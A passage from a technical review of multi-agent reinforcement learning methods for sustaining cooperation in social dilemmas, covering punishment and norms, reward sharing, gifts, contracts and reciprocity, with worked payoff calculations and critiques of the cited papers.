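- **Both together** produced cooperation fastest and in the largest amount, yet these populations always earned the least. Each interaction gave agents two chances to punish a cooperator by mistake, at a joint cost of 13 each time.

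Agents also kept making a fifth of their punishment choices at random, so they punished some cooperators regardless of what they had learned. This probably added to the losses in the combined populations. Partner selection had a smaller effect. It raised cooperation under direct punishment and smoothed cycles of defection and punishment, but slightly slowed the populations with third-party punishment.

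### Learning whom to punish

Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents were told who had defected. To punish a defector in a spatial game, they would have to notice the defection themselves, reach the defector and aim. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied how agents learn these skills.

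Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, looked for berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, any further berries were worth only 1 point to that agent. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, and agents without any rule never learned to avoid the poison.

In a second condition, the poisonous berry was taboo. Any agent that ate it changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. An agent that fired the beam lost 20 points and its target lost 35, but an agent that hit a marked offender received 35, for a net gain of 15. The group as a whole still lost 20. Agents now learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because the punishment came much sooner than the illness.

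The third condition added a taboo on a harmless berry, with the same mark and the same reward for punishing. This rule has no direct benefit and doubles the number of berries agents must avoid. But in the middle of training, these groups earned more than those with only the useful taboo, even after accounting for losses from punishment. The advantage was statistically significant in the fourth and fifth of ten training stages, after correction for multiple comparisons.

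Köster and colleagues attribute the advantage to practice. Agents use the same skill to chase and hit a marked agent whichever taboo it has broken, so extra offences give them more practice at enforcing both rules. They have to learn separately which berries to avoid, but they learn this faster when punishment is quick and reliable. Early in training, the agents stopped hitting unmarked targets. They then became better at hitting marked ones, and only after that began to eat fewer taboo berries.

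The researchers checked this by placing single agents in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Agents trained with both taboos were quicker to punish the marked agent and more reluctant to approach a poisonous berry. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more early in training were poisoned less later (correlation −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was −0.39, too weak to rule out chance in 15 populations.

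An earlier theoretical paper, *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), reached the related conclusion that groups with more arbitrary rules achieve higher payoffs if those rules do not themselves lower payoffs. In its simulations, the extra rules gave agents better information about whether their group enforces rules, while in the berry game such rules gave agents practice.

The berry experiment doesn't show that punishment solves a social dilemma, because berries were plentiful and each agent would have avoided the poison out of self-interest if it had known about it. The designers also chose the taboos and rewarded the punishers. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how punishment could arise without that reward.

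### A classifier of approved behaviour

Vinitsky and colleagues removed the built-in taboos and had agents infer from one another's sanctions what the group disapproves of. They used a public record of every occasion on which one agent had another within range of its beam. The record contained what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Each agent trained its own classifier, a neural network that estimates from such an image how likely the group is to punish. The agent then received an extra reward:

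- +α if it punished and its classifier gave punishment a probability of at least 0.5;
- −β if it punished and the probability was below 0.5;
- nothing if it didn't punish.

The researchers usually set β to twice α, so an agent lost more reward for a mistaken sanction than it gained for a correct one. This bonus also deals with second-order free riding, because it rewards agents for punishing in line with the group. Like the reward for hitting a marked offender, the incentive comes from the designer.

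Suppose agents happen to hit free riders slightly more often than others early in training. The classifiers learn this pattern, and the bonus encourages more sanctions of the same kind, which make the pattern clearer. Free riding then reduces an agent's return more, and so does working towards a different goal from the rest of the group.

The researchers tested this in a 16-agent version of Allelopathic Harvest with three berry colours and in a Cleanup variant with two kinds of pollution, where cleaning helps only if agents concentrate on one kind. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it has recently done, and grey usually indicates a free rider. Groups with classifiers coordinated better and earned more than ordinary learners, counting losses from sanctions but not the bonus. The number of hits stayed about the same in one game and rose in the other, so the improvement came from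 better-targeted hits (a higher q − u in the slope above) rather than fewer of them.

The process can also reinforce a bad choice. In Allelopathic Harvest, half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green. If they happened to plant blue early on and punished free riders, their classifiers learned to classify blue as approved. Some groups then settled on blue, even though none of their members preferred it.

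The classifiers also had to stop learning partway through training. When they kept learning in the Cleanup variant, returns rose sharply and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Agents exploring at random may still punish cooperators after most free riding has ended, and the classifiers then learn that cooperators deserve punishment. Or the classifiers may forget how to label free riding once it becomes rare, which allows it to return. A frozen classifier avoids both problems but can't adapt if the group later needs a different norm.

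Agents that learned only from sanctions they had observed themselves did worse than those with the full public record, but still better than ordinary learners, so the record wasn't essential. A visible sign of recent behaviour probably matters more, because the classifier's input is a single image. Unless the game marked it, an agent that had just eaten the last apple of a patch would look the same as one that had eaten any other apple.

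### Sanctions that assign roles

Punishing every agent that isn't cleaning would be a poor policy in Cleanup, because the group also needs agents to pick apples. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) models sanctions that depend on roles. Each agent repeatedly chooses a role, mostly the one that has brought the highest reward so far. A table specifies how much an agent in one role must reward or punish an agent in another. Everyone in the group follows the same table, which has k² entries for k roles.

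An evolutionary search changes the table's entries at random and keeps a change if it improves the group's score,

$$R - \lambda\,\lVert S\rVert_0$$

where R is the average payoff, S is the table, ‖S‖₀ counts its non-zero entries, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises extra rules. Independent searches tended to arrive at similar, simpler norms when this penalty was in place.

The evolved norms redistributed rewards towards useful roles that earned little. Suppose four harvesters earn 4 each and the cleaner they depend on earns nothing. If each harvester gives the cleaner 0.8, all five end with 3.2, and cleaning earns as much as harvesting. Fines alone could also make harvesting less attractive, but would waste part of the harvest. Yaman and colleagues report that groups with evolved norms had higher collective payoffs than groups of self-interested or altruistic agents.

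The agents in Yaman and colleagues' model had no choice about whether to sanction. The table determined every payment and fine, except that agents without recent rewards could not pay others. Yaman and colleagues justify this by assuming a metanorm that makes everyone comply. Their model therefore shows which sanctions could support a division of labour, but not why a self-interested agent would carry them out.

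### Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation

A method from May 2026 tries to adjust punishment to both the offence and the offender's response. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, give each agent a network called a defection predictor. Agent i's predictor assigns a probability σ(a) to each action a that agent j could take, given what agent i sees and what the other agents do. It learns to favour actions that leave agent i with a low reward, by maximising

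$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}[-r^i] + \beta H(\sigma)$$

H is the entropy of the distribution, which is larger when the probabilities are more even, and β (not the penalty of the previous method) sets the weight on H. In a given situation, the best σ(a) is proportional to exp(−r^i(a)/β), where r^i(a) is agent i's reward if agent j takes action a. In the public goods game, agent i earns 0.6 less if agent j keeps its stake, so σ always gives keeping the higher probability.

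An action counts as a defection if its probability is above 1/|A|, the value for an even spread over all |A| actions. The punisher then sets the intensity of its sanction to

$$w = \frac{\sigma(a)}{\max_{a'}\sigma(a')}$$

The punisher loses w·c and the target loses w·δ, where w is a learned weight that depends on the target's contribution, c is the punisher's loss when w is 1, and δ is the maximum fine. In a public goods game with four levels of contribution, the learned weights were 1 for giving nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 for the two small contributions, and 0 for a full contribution.

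These weights measure how an action compares with the target's other options, so the worst action has a weight of 1 even if it barely harms the punisher. The predictor also accounts for only the punisher's own reward, and the formula includes only the reward at that step. Tang and colleagues didn't test Cleanup or Harvest, where much of the harm comes later and affects everyone.

The third component is the probability of punishing. The punisher divides time into windows and checks whether the target's defections have fallen from one window to the next. It then uses

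$$p = 1 - \frac{\text{number of past windows in which punishment was ineffective}}{\text{number of past windows assessed}}$$

The method treats the first two windows as effective by default and doesn't count a low, steady rate of defection as failure. Against an agent that always defects, the probability in window m is 1/(m − 1), so it falls from 1/2 in window 3 to 1/10 in window 11. The decline saves the punisher money, but an agent that ignores the early fines soon faces very few.

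### Testing its claims

Tang and colleagues present a proof that their agents converge to cooperation in the public goods game. The proof uses the slope derived above and gives the same condition, δ > 0.1. That condition is sufficient only if all four other agents punish every defection at full strength. If they punish with probability p, the fine must exceed 0.1/p, and the method lowers p when punishment seems not to work.

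In simulations by Tang and colleagues, a fine of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every cost of punishing they tried. With a fine of 0.2, cooperation failed when punishing cost 0.5 or more. The proof doesn't predict this, because the cost of punishing others is the same whether or not an agent contributes, so it cancels out. Tang and colleagues say that a high cost hinders learning when deterrence is weak. One possible reason is noise, since each agent's reward also fluctuates with the sanctions it has to impose.

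A more serious limitation is that the rule for punishing is fixed in advance. The agent's policy determines its moves in the game, while the predictor and the formulas determine whether it punishes and how hard. Punishing reduces the agent's reward, but the agent can't learn to avoid this loss by refusing to punish, so the method rules out second-order free riding by assumption.

One baseline trained a separate network to learn whom to punish in order to maximise the group's reward. It failed to produce cooperation in any of the four larger games. The new method did better than all the baselines in these games, which suggests that much of its advantage came from its built-in rule.

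The researchers also chose the fines to outweigh the gains from defection, which requires knowing those gains beforehand. In the Coin Game, taking the other player's coin earns a reward of 1, and the fine is 1.1. In the Snowdrift game, an agent that clears a pile of snow loses 4, and each of the four agents gains 6. An agent that leaves the job to another avoids that loss, but three fines of 2.1 total 6.3. The Stag Hunt and a 12-agent foraging game had their own settings.

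Tang and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by replacing the trained predictor with a random one and, separately, fixing the probability of punishing at 1. The table gives the group's average reward over five training runs.

| | Full method | Random predictor | Probability fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.63 | 0.01 | 24.62 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 18.96 | 0.01 | 18.96 |
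| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

The predictor is essential, but the changing probability, which gives the method its name, made a difference of less than 0.2% in every game. Tang and colleagues explain that agents trained together soon stop defecting, so there is almost nothing to punish. The changing probability helped only against partners programmed to keep defecting, whom agents without it kept punishing to no effect.

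The totals in the table also leave out the fines and the reward agents lose by imposing them, because Tang and colleagues report "environment reward", defined as the reward before punishment. This measure excludes most of the benefit that the changing probability could bring, since the changing probability is supposed to reduce wasteful punishment. If defection really had become rare by the end of training, the omitted losses would be small at that point. They could be much larger earlier, or for groups that continued to defect.

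### When punishment makes things worse

In the Coin Game, Tang and colleagues also tried agents with a classifier of approved behaviour and a bonus for following it. Both players ended up punishing every action. They collected the bonus and never learned to collect coins. With only two players, each classifier learns from a record that the pair alone produces, so an early habit of punishing has little to correct it. (Tang and colleagues credit this baseline to the paper by Yaman and colleagues, though its name and description match the agent of Vinitsky and colleagues. It may differ from the original.)

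Punishing cooperators reduces their returns through fines and also lowers q − u, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's populations with direct punishment, the agents recovered from such a phase because an agent that punished a cooperator lost 10 in reward. With Vinitsky and colleagues' unfrozen classifiers, punishing cooperators may have become a norm. Language models also infer rules that don't exist. In *NormGym* (2026), only 34% of the rules GPT-5.6 Sol inferred were at least partly correct.

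Accurate fines can still consume what cooperation produces, as they largely did among the envious agents in Harvest. In the public goods game, each contribution is worth a net 2 to the group. If all four others punish a free rider, the group loses 4(c + d). When agents contribute with probability p, the group therefore does better than one in which nobody contributes or punishes only if

$$2p > 4(c+d)(1-p)$$

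If agents always punish free riders at full strength and c = d = 0.15, they have to contribute more than 37.5% of the time for the group's net return to be positive. With c = d = 0.7, the values Tang and colleagues used for this game, they have to contribute more than about 74% of the time. At those values, five agents who contribute half the time together earn 5 per round from the environment, but fines and the cost of imposing them bring the group's net return down to −9.

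## Sharing rewards, gifts and contracts

A fine takes reward from a free rider without giving it to anyone else. If the same amount goes to the other agents instead, free riding still becomes less rewarding, but the group's total reward stays the same. Such transfers also change the game, because each agent's reward then depends partly on what the others earn.

### Keeping a share and spreading the rest

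In the simplest arrangement, every agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, call this reward exchange. With N agents, agent i ends up with

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

In the five-player public goods game, an agent that contributes loses 0.4 on balance and gives each of the other four 0.6, or 2.4 in all. It bears a share s of its own loss and gets back a quarter of 1 − s of the others' gain, so contributing changes its reward by

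$$-0.4\,s + \frac{1-s}{4}\times 2.4 = 0.6 - s$$

Each agent can therefore keep up to 60% of its reward before free riding becomes the better choice again. In general, the limit is the multiplier divided by the number of players, so with 30 players and a multiplier of 3, each would have to keep less than 10%.

If all five agents contribute, each earns 2 and the transfers cancel out. If one keeps its stake, it earns 2.4 before transfers and the others earn 1.4 each. With s = 0.6, the transfers change these payoffs to 2.0 and 1.5. The free rider then earns the same as it would have by contributing, and its lead over each of the others falls from 1 to 0.5.

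Willis and colleagues call the largest workable s the game's symmetrical self-interest level. Apt and Schäfer (2011) proposed an older measure in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*. They add a fraction α of the group's total payoff to every player's payoff, and define the selfishness level as the smallest α at which the best outcome for the group becomes an equilibrium. In the public goods game, a contribution lowers the contributor's own payoff by 0.4 and raises the total by 2, so α is 0.4/2 = 0.2. The two measures agree here because each agent weights its own payoff by 1.2 and every other agent's by 0.2, the same ratio as 0.6 to 0.1 under reward exchange.

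However, Apt and Schäfer's bonus must be added to what the players earn. If all five contribute, the group earns 10 and would need another 10 to give each player a bonus equal to a fifth of the group's earnings. Reward exchange needs no added reward because it only redistributes what the agents have earned.

Apt and Schäfer also find that the selfishness level of a tragedy of the commons is infinite. When the total harvest is at its highest, an agent that takes slightly more clearly benefits but barely reduces the group's total. No finite bonus removes that incentive completely, although a small one reduces the overuse.

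### Paying only the agents that matter

Equal spreading wastes reward when agents affect only some of the others. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a defector gains 1. In the first, a cooperator gives 1.5 to each of the other two players. In the second, the players form a ring and a cooperator gives 3 to one neighbour. With equal spreading, players can keep at most 3/5 of their reward in both games.

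In the ring, each player needs to share its reward only with the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it. If every player passes on a quarter of its reward, a player gets back 0.75 for cooperating, the same as it would keep from defecting. Players can therefore keep up to 3/4 of their rewards in a ring of any size. If they instead shared equally with all the other players, they could keep only about 9% in a ring of 30.

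Willis and colleagues use linear programming to find such minimal transfers. Their program maximises the smallest share any player keeps, while ensuring that no player ever gains by defecting. It requires the complete payoff table, and its running time roughly triples with each added player, reaching 86 seconds for 17 players in one test game. The method is therefore impractical for games like Cleanup.

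Transfers that secure cooperation can divide the proceeds in a way some agents would dispute. In one example, mutual cooperation earns one player 9 and the other 3. After the minimal transfers, 4 points remain that the richer player can't keep, because keeping them would make defection profitable again. If they go to the other player, both end with 6. Willis and colleagues suggest giving such surpluses to a neutral "lawyer", who distributes them among the players that cooperated, using an agreed rule. One such rule gives the two players 8 and 4.

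### Full sharing and the lazy agent

At s = 1/N every agent receives the group's average reward, so whatever raises the total also benefits each agent. An agent no longer gains by free riding, but it may still do nothing because it never learns to contribute. Researchers call this a lazy agent, which, unlike a free rider, would receive a higher reward if it contributed.

Sharing rewards equally creates a credit assignment problem. In a team of seven, an agent receives only 1/7 of the reward for each apple it picks, and it receives the same share of its teammates' apples even if it does nothing. An agent that stands still earns as much as the six that work, and the learning algorithm may reinforce standing still because reward kept arriving. If the agent tries to help but gets in a teammate's way, the shared reward falls, which further discourages it from helping.

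In the public goods game, this problem worsens as the number of players grows. Under full sharing among five players, contributing raises an agent's reward by 0.4. If the others each contribute half the time, their choices alone give that reward a standard deviation of 0.4. With 30 players, the benefit of contributing falls to 0.07 but the standard deviation falls only to 0.18, so an agent needs about seven times as many rounds to detect the benefit.

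*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* tested whether partial sharing is enough in seven-agent versions of Harvest and Cleanup. The researchers first trained agents on their own rewards, then gradually lowered s, the share of its own reward that each agent keeps. With seven agents, full sharing is s = 0.14. In Harvest, the average collective return rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29, and further sharing did not improve it. In Cleanup, the return was highest at s = 0.25.

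In separate runs without the gradual schedule, these partial shares also did better than full sharing. The researchers suggest that keeping more of its own reward makes an agent less likely to become lazy, but they did not measure idleness directly. Idleness can also help a team. In Harvest, one agent alone earned more than all seven did with sharing, so a team with fully shared rewards would have done better if six of them had stayed in an empty corner.

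Sharing also rewards work that earns nothing directly. In a recorded run of Cleanup, one agent learned to clean full time and picked no apples. Without sharing, such an agent receives no reward. At s = 0.25, it receives an eighth of the reward for every apple the others pick. If the other six pick equal amounts, its total is 86% of what each of them receives.

### Learning how much to share

*D3C* lets agents learn their shares during training. Each agent controls how it divides its own reward and starts by keeping 99%. While its policy learns from the mixed rewards, it adjusts the division by trial and error:

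1. It makes a small random change to its shares and keeps the change for a random number of training steps.
2. It checks whether its return has fallen.
3. If so, it moves its shares in the opposite direction. Otherwise it leaves them as they were.

This rule resembles win-stay, lose-shift, applied to the trend in returns. The researchers derived it from an upper bound on the price of anarchy near the agents' current policies, because computing the exact price of anarchy would require finding the game's worst equilibrium.

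In the Coin Game, pairs came close to the return of agents trained on their combined reward, but some alternated between cooperation and defection. In Cleanup, the method raised both collective and individual returns above those of ordinary learners. Agents trained to maximise the group's total always settled on three pickers and two cleaners. With learned shares, the agents took turns at both jobs and all earned something, but their total was lower. Willis and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to the method's bias towards small transfers. Transfers neither create nor destroy reward, but agents aren't all guaranteed to gain by taking part.

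### Gifts as an action

Agents can also decide on each transfer as they play. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten deep Q-learners in Harvest a second beam, which divides a gift of 1 equally among all agents within range. They compared three rules for who pays:

- The giver loses 1 for every gift that reaches someone.
- Each agent has a separate budget of 40 gifts per episode, which it cannot spend on itself.
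- Each agent earns one gift for every two apples it picks.

Only the first rule, where giving lowers the giver's own reward, prevented the usual long collapse of the apple stock. Agents under this rule reached their best returns around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

Lupu and Precup argue that agents learned to aim the time-out beam early, which probably explains the result better than generosity does. Early in training, agents choose many actions at random, so they sometimes give gifts by accident. An agent avoids that loss if nobody is in range, and it can clear the area by hitting others with the beam. When apples became scarce, agents with gifts removed rivals more accurately while firing about a quarter as often as agents without them.

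Gifts may also have encouraged some restraint. When the researchers disabled both beams during testing, agents trained with costly gifts became greedy more slowly, although they too eventually stripped the orchard.

Under all three rules, agents eventually stopped choosing to give gifts. A gift that immediately lowers the giver's return helps the giver only if the recipient later behaves differently, and an independent learner is unlikely to detect that change. The agents also couldn't tell one another apart, so they couldn't favour those that gave something back. Gifts had little lasting effect on equality. Equality was very low early on under the rule where gifts lowered the giver's return, but only while some agents had negative returns.

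### Learning what a payment will change

An agent has a reason to reward another if it can predict how the reward will affect the recipient's learning. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces LIO, a method based on this idea. Each agent has a second neural network that sets how much it rewards the others. The agent trains this network by calculating how a reward changes the recipient's next policy update and how that update affects the agent's own later return.

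A simplified public goods game shows the calculation. Agent i pays agent j an amount g whenever j contributes. With learning rate λ, agent j's probability of contributing becomes p′ = p + λ(g − 0.4). Agent i gains 0.6 from each contribution and pays g for it, so its expected gain and the slope of that gain in g are

$$V = (0.6-g)\,p', \qquad \frac{dV}{dg} = \lambda(0.6-g) - p'$$

An ordinary learner treats p as fixed, so it accounts only for the reward it loses by making the payment. The first term in the slope is the benefit of changing what j learns, which exceeds that loss while j rarely contributes. Any payment between 0.4 and 0.6 benefits both agents.

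The agent that pays can still earn the least. If one agent keeps its stake and pays each of the other four just over 0.4 to contribute, it earns about 0.8 and they earn about 1.8 each. This is more than the 0 it would earn if nobody contributed, but it would earn even more if another agent paid instead, so agents can free ride on others' payments, as they can with punishment.

According to *D3C*, LIO achieved a high collective return and a division of labour in a very restricted version of Cleanup. *D3C* also objects that LIO lets agents give each other extra reward without explaining where it comes from, and that a penalty on giving keeps the total reward only approximately in balance.

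### Binding contracts

A contract can make payment depend on what an agent does. In the public goods game, the players could agree that anyone who keeps its stake pays each of the other four slightly more than 0.1. This would deter free riding just as fines of that size would. If everyone contributes, nobody pays and all earn 2.

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds contracts to Markov games and proves that every subgame-perfect equilibrium then has the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, including points the plan would never reach. The result requires a fully observed game and a sufficiently rich set of contracts. Agents in Cleanup and Harvest usually see only part of the map, so the theorem does not directly apply to those games.

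A contract can give the group its highest total return and still divide that return unevenly. Suppose one of five players proposes a contract that takes effect only if the other four all accept, and without a contract everyone earns 0. The proposer can require everyone to contribute and each of the others to pay the proposer almost 2. The others still do slightly better by accepting than by refusing, so the group earns 10 and the proposer takes nearly all of it. Equality is then close to its minimum of 0.2.

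An equilibrium result also doesn't show that learning agents will find the equilibrium. Christoffersen and colleagues report practical difficulties in training and propose a method, MOCA, which led to high collective returns in several dilemmas. Willis and colleagues object that these contracts are burdensome to write because they may have to cover every combination of actions in every state. Five agents with eight actions each have 32,768 combinations per state, whereas reward exchange needs only one number.

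### Incentives when the game's rewards change

A payment that is large enough at first may become too small if the game's rewards grow. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with DRIVE, which bases payments on differences between agents' rewards. When an agent does at least as well as it expected, it reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward for the current training epoch minus the reported reward. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has sent.

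With two agents, this leaves a defector with the average reward of the agent it exploits. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. If one agent always exploits the other, the victim's average reward is −3. The victim then transfers −3 − 0 = −3 to the defector, which leaves the defector with −3 and the victim with 0.

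Altmann and colleagues conclude that cooperation becomes each agent's best choice, but their proof relies on repeated exploitation. If two agents have cooperated for a long time and one defects once, the victim's average is still about −1, so the defector also receives about −1, hardly less than it would have earned by cooperating.

The swap works equally well if all rewards grow tenfold, because the differences grow with them. Another method, MATE, uses tokens of fixed value. In this game a token must be worth at least 1, and after a tenfold increase in rewards it would have to be worth at least 10.

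The researchers tested the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and a 12-agent Harvest, with 20 runs per method. During training, they gradually raised the rewards, shrank them towards zero, raised them in steps or made them fluctuate. DRIVE maintained cooperation throughout, apart from brief dips when fluctuating rewards came close to zero. MATE performed about as well when rewards were unchanged but deteriorated in nearly all the other tests. LIO performed well under every change in the four-agent Coin Game but did worse elsewhere.

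The rival methods kept their original settings, so these tests show which methods work without retuning but don't show which would work best after retuning. For example, inequity aversion used β = 0.05. According to the researchers' payoff table, this setting subtracts only 0.15 from a defector that gains 1, so it would fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma at any scale.

DRIVE also depends on honest replies. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could lead to unjustified penalties, and under their formula an agent can also gain by lying. If the agent with the lowest reply understates its average by 5, its own adjusted reward rises by 5 and the other agent's falls by 5.

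### Who enforces payment, and who joins

The methods differ in what information they need and in what ensures payment.

| Method | Information needed | What ensures payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward exchange | every agent's reward | an agreement made before the game |
| D3C | every agent's reward at each step | the training program, using shares the agents set |
| Gifts | which agents are within range | nothing; each gift is voluntary |
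| LIO | others' actions, policies, payment rules and returns | the giver's own payment network |
| Contracts | the behaviour that triggers a payment | a binding agreement |
| DRIVE | neighbours' rewards and averages | a protocol that all agents follow honestly |

In simulations, the software transfers the reward between agents. Outside simulations, Willis and colleagues suggest legal contracts, blockchain programs that pay automatically, or agents that act through programs the other agents can inspect beforehand.

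Agents may still refuse to join. Suppose only four of the five players in the public goods game agree to share rewards. Each of the four still gains by contributing if it keeps less than 60% of its own reward. The fifth player then free rides and earns 2.4, while the four earn 1.4 each. It would earn only 2 if it joined and contributed. The group can remove this temptation by agreeing to share only if all five sign, since a refusal would then leave everyone with 0.

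This condition does not help when a player expects the others to cooperate without an agreement. Willis and colleagues point out that in Chicken, such a player can earn 4 by defecting but would earn only 3 by signing.

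## Reciprocity, reputation and choice of partner

Agents that refuse to sign an agreement may still cooperate if their later returns depend on what they do now. Under conditional cooperation, an agent cooperates only with partners that have cooperated, so a free rider soon runs out of agents to exploit. This requires no fines or payments, but the agents have to meet again and give enough weight to later rewards.

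Take the Prisoner's Dilemma introduced earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim). Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. An agent can expect

$$\text{cooperating: } \frac{3}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{defecting: } 4 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Cooperating is better if γ is above 1/3. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, gives the same threshold. An agent facing it could also alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 4 and 0 in turn, but this is also worse than steady cooperation if γ is above 1/3.

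Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting and each averages a payoff of 2 per round instead of 3, until another accident breaks the pattern.

In larger groups, retaliation also harms the other contributors, whereas a fine falls only on the free rider. In the five-player public goods game, suppose four players contribute until somebody keeps its stake, then stop contributing. The fifth player gains 0.4 once by free riding and loses 2 in every later round, so any γ above 1/6 deters it. But if it free rides anyway, the other four each net 0 per round after they stop, although they could have netted 1.4 by continuing.

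### Recognising defection in a grid world

An image of the Coin Game shows where the players and coins are, but not who took which coin earlier. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that agents seeing only the current image can't sustain cooperation, because they can't base their behaviour on the past. Single actions are also ambiguous, since two cooperative players may take different routes to the same coin.

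Their 2017 agent judges actions by their value to the partner:

1. The agent starts with a cooperative and a defecting policy, trained on joint and individual rewards as before.
2. During the game, the agent follows the cooperative policy. When its partner departs from that policy, the agent simulates the game from both the actual and the cooperative action, and records the partner's extra reward as a debit.
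3. Once the total debit passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than it gained, and then returns to cooperation.

In the Coin Game, a player gains about 1 point by taking a coin of the other player's colour. Mutual defection earned each player 66 points less than mutual cooperation, or about 0.13 points less per step if an episode lasts 500 steps. At that rate, roughly eight steps of retaliation cancel the gain from one coin.

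Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner does best by cooperating if the discounted value it would lose by moving from permanent cooperation to permanent defection exceeds its largest one-off gain divided by γ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this condition is 2/(1 − γ) > 1/γ, which again gives γ > 1/3. The proof also assumes that any two cooperative policies are compatible. This assumption fails in Cleanup, where two agents that both follow the harvester's part of a cooperative plan leave the river dirty.

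In the Coin Game, pairs of these agents earned 63 each, close to the 68 of unconditional cooperators. A partner earned 33 more by always cooperating with such an agent than by always defecting, but with an unconditional cooperator it earned 41 more by always defecting. Another agent switched permanently to defection after any action its cooperative policy would not have chosen. It treated harmless differences as defection, so pairs of these agents earned only 2 each, the same as defectors.

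A new selfish learner paired with the switching agent in the Coin Game learned to cooperate, while learners paired with unconditional cooperators or defectors learned to take every coin. The designers built reciprocity into the switching agent, but agents that anticipate one another's learning can learn to reciprocate on their own.

### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

Simulating the game after every suspicious action takes a lot of computation, and is impossible if the agent can't see its partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, instead let the agent use its own rewards to judge whether its partner is cooperating. In their game Fishery, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish appear on each side and mature as they swim across. Catching a young fish gives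 a reward of 1 and catching a mature one gives 3, so cooperation means leaving young fish to mature for the other agent.

If one fish starts on each side per round and agents catch every fish they try for, two cooperators get 3 each. A lone defector gets 4, its victim gets nothing, and two defectors get 1 each. These are the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma above. The agent cooperates while its average reward is above

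$$(1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}$$

where ρ_CC is its average reward when both cooperate, ρ_CD its average when only it cooperates, and α sets how lenient it is. With α = 0.05, the threshold in the simplified lake is 2.85. In the experiments, Peysakhovich and Lerer lowered the threshold further to allow for bad luck, by replacing ρ_CC with a value that 90% of simulated cooperative games exceeded. This reduces mistaken retaliation but lets more defectors go unnoticed.

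A partner can exploit the leniency. In the simplified lake, it can defect in slightly less than one round in twenty without ever pushing the average below 2.85. It can also build up a good record and then defect continuously. After 100 cooperative rounds, the average falls below the threshold only in the sixth round of defection, and after 1,000 only in the 53rd.

The method's guarantees hold only in the long run, and only if the game's starting state does not affect long-run average rewards. Harvest does not meet this condition because a stripped patch never regrows. Luck is also a problem, as a modified version of the video game Pong showed. A player that scores gets 1 and its opponent loses 2, so the two do best together if neither scores. In a riskier version, the opponent loses 20, but only one time in ten.

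| Game and agent | Return when paired with its own type | Return against a defector, minus what a defector would get | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, reward-based | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Pong, switching agent of 2017 | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong, reward-based | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong, switching agent of 2017 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

The reward-based agent, which needs less computation, did as well as the switching agent in ordinary Pong. In the risky version, a defector could score several times before the first large loss revealed the defection, so defecting became profitable. The switching agent was less affected because it evaluates the expected effect of a partner's action when the partner takes it.

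### Matching another agent's helpfulness

Both of these agents choose between two fixed policies, but cooperation in Cleanup comes in degrees. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained "imitators" to match how helpful another agent had recently been. The other agent, the "innovator", was an ordinary selfish learner. An imitator received the game's reward plus a rescaled version of

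$$-(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}})^2$$

where N measures recent helpfulness. If the innovator has just removed six units of waste and an imitator two, the penalty before rescaling is 16. It would also be 16 if the imitator had removed ten, so an imitator avoids doing much more than the innovator as well as much less.

In one version the researchers defined N by hand. In Cleanup, for example, it was the amount of waste removed. In the other version, a neural network learned how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered the imitator's later return. In the Coin Game, this network gave an average value of −0.35 to taking the wrong coin and almost zero to everything else. The imitator applied the same network to its own actions, which makes sense only if both agents have the same abilities and rewards.

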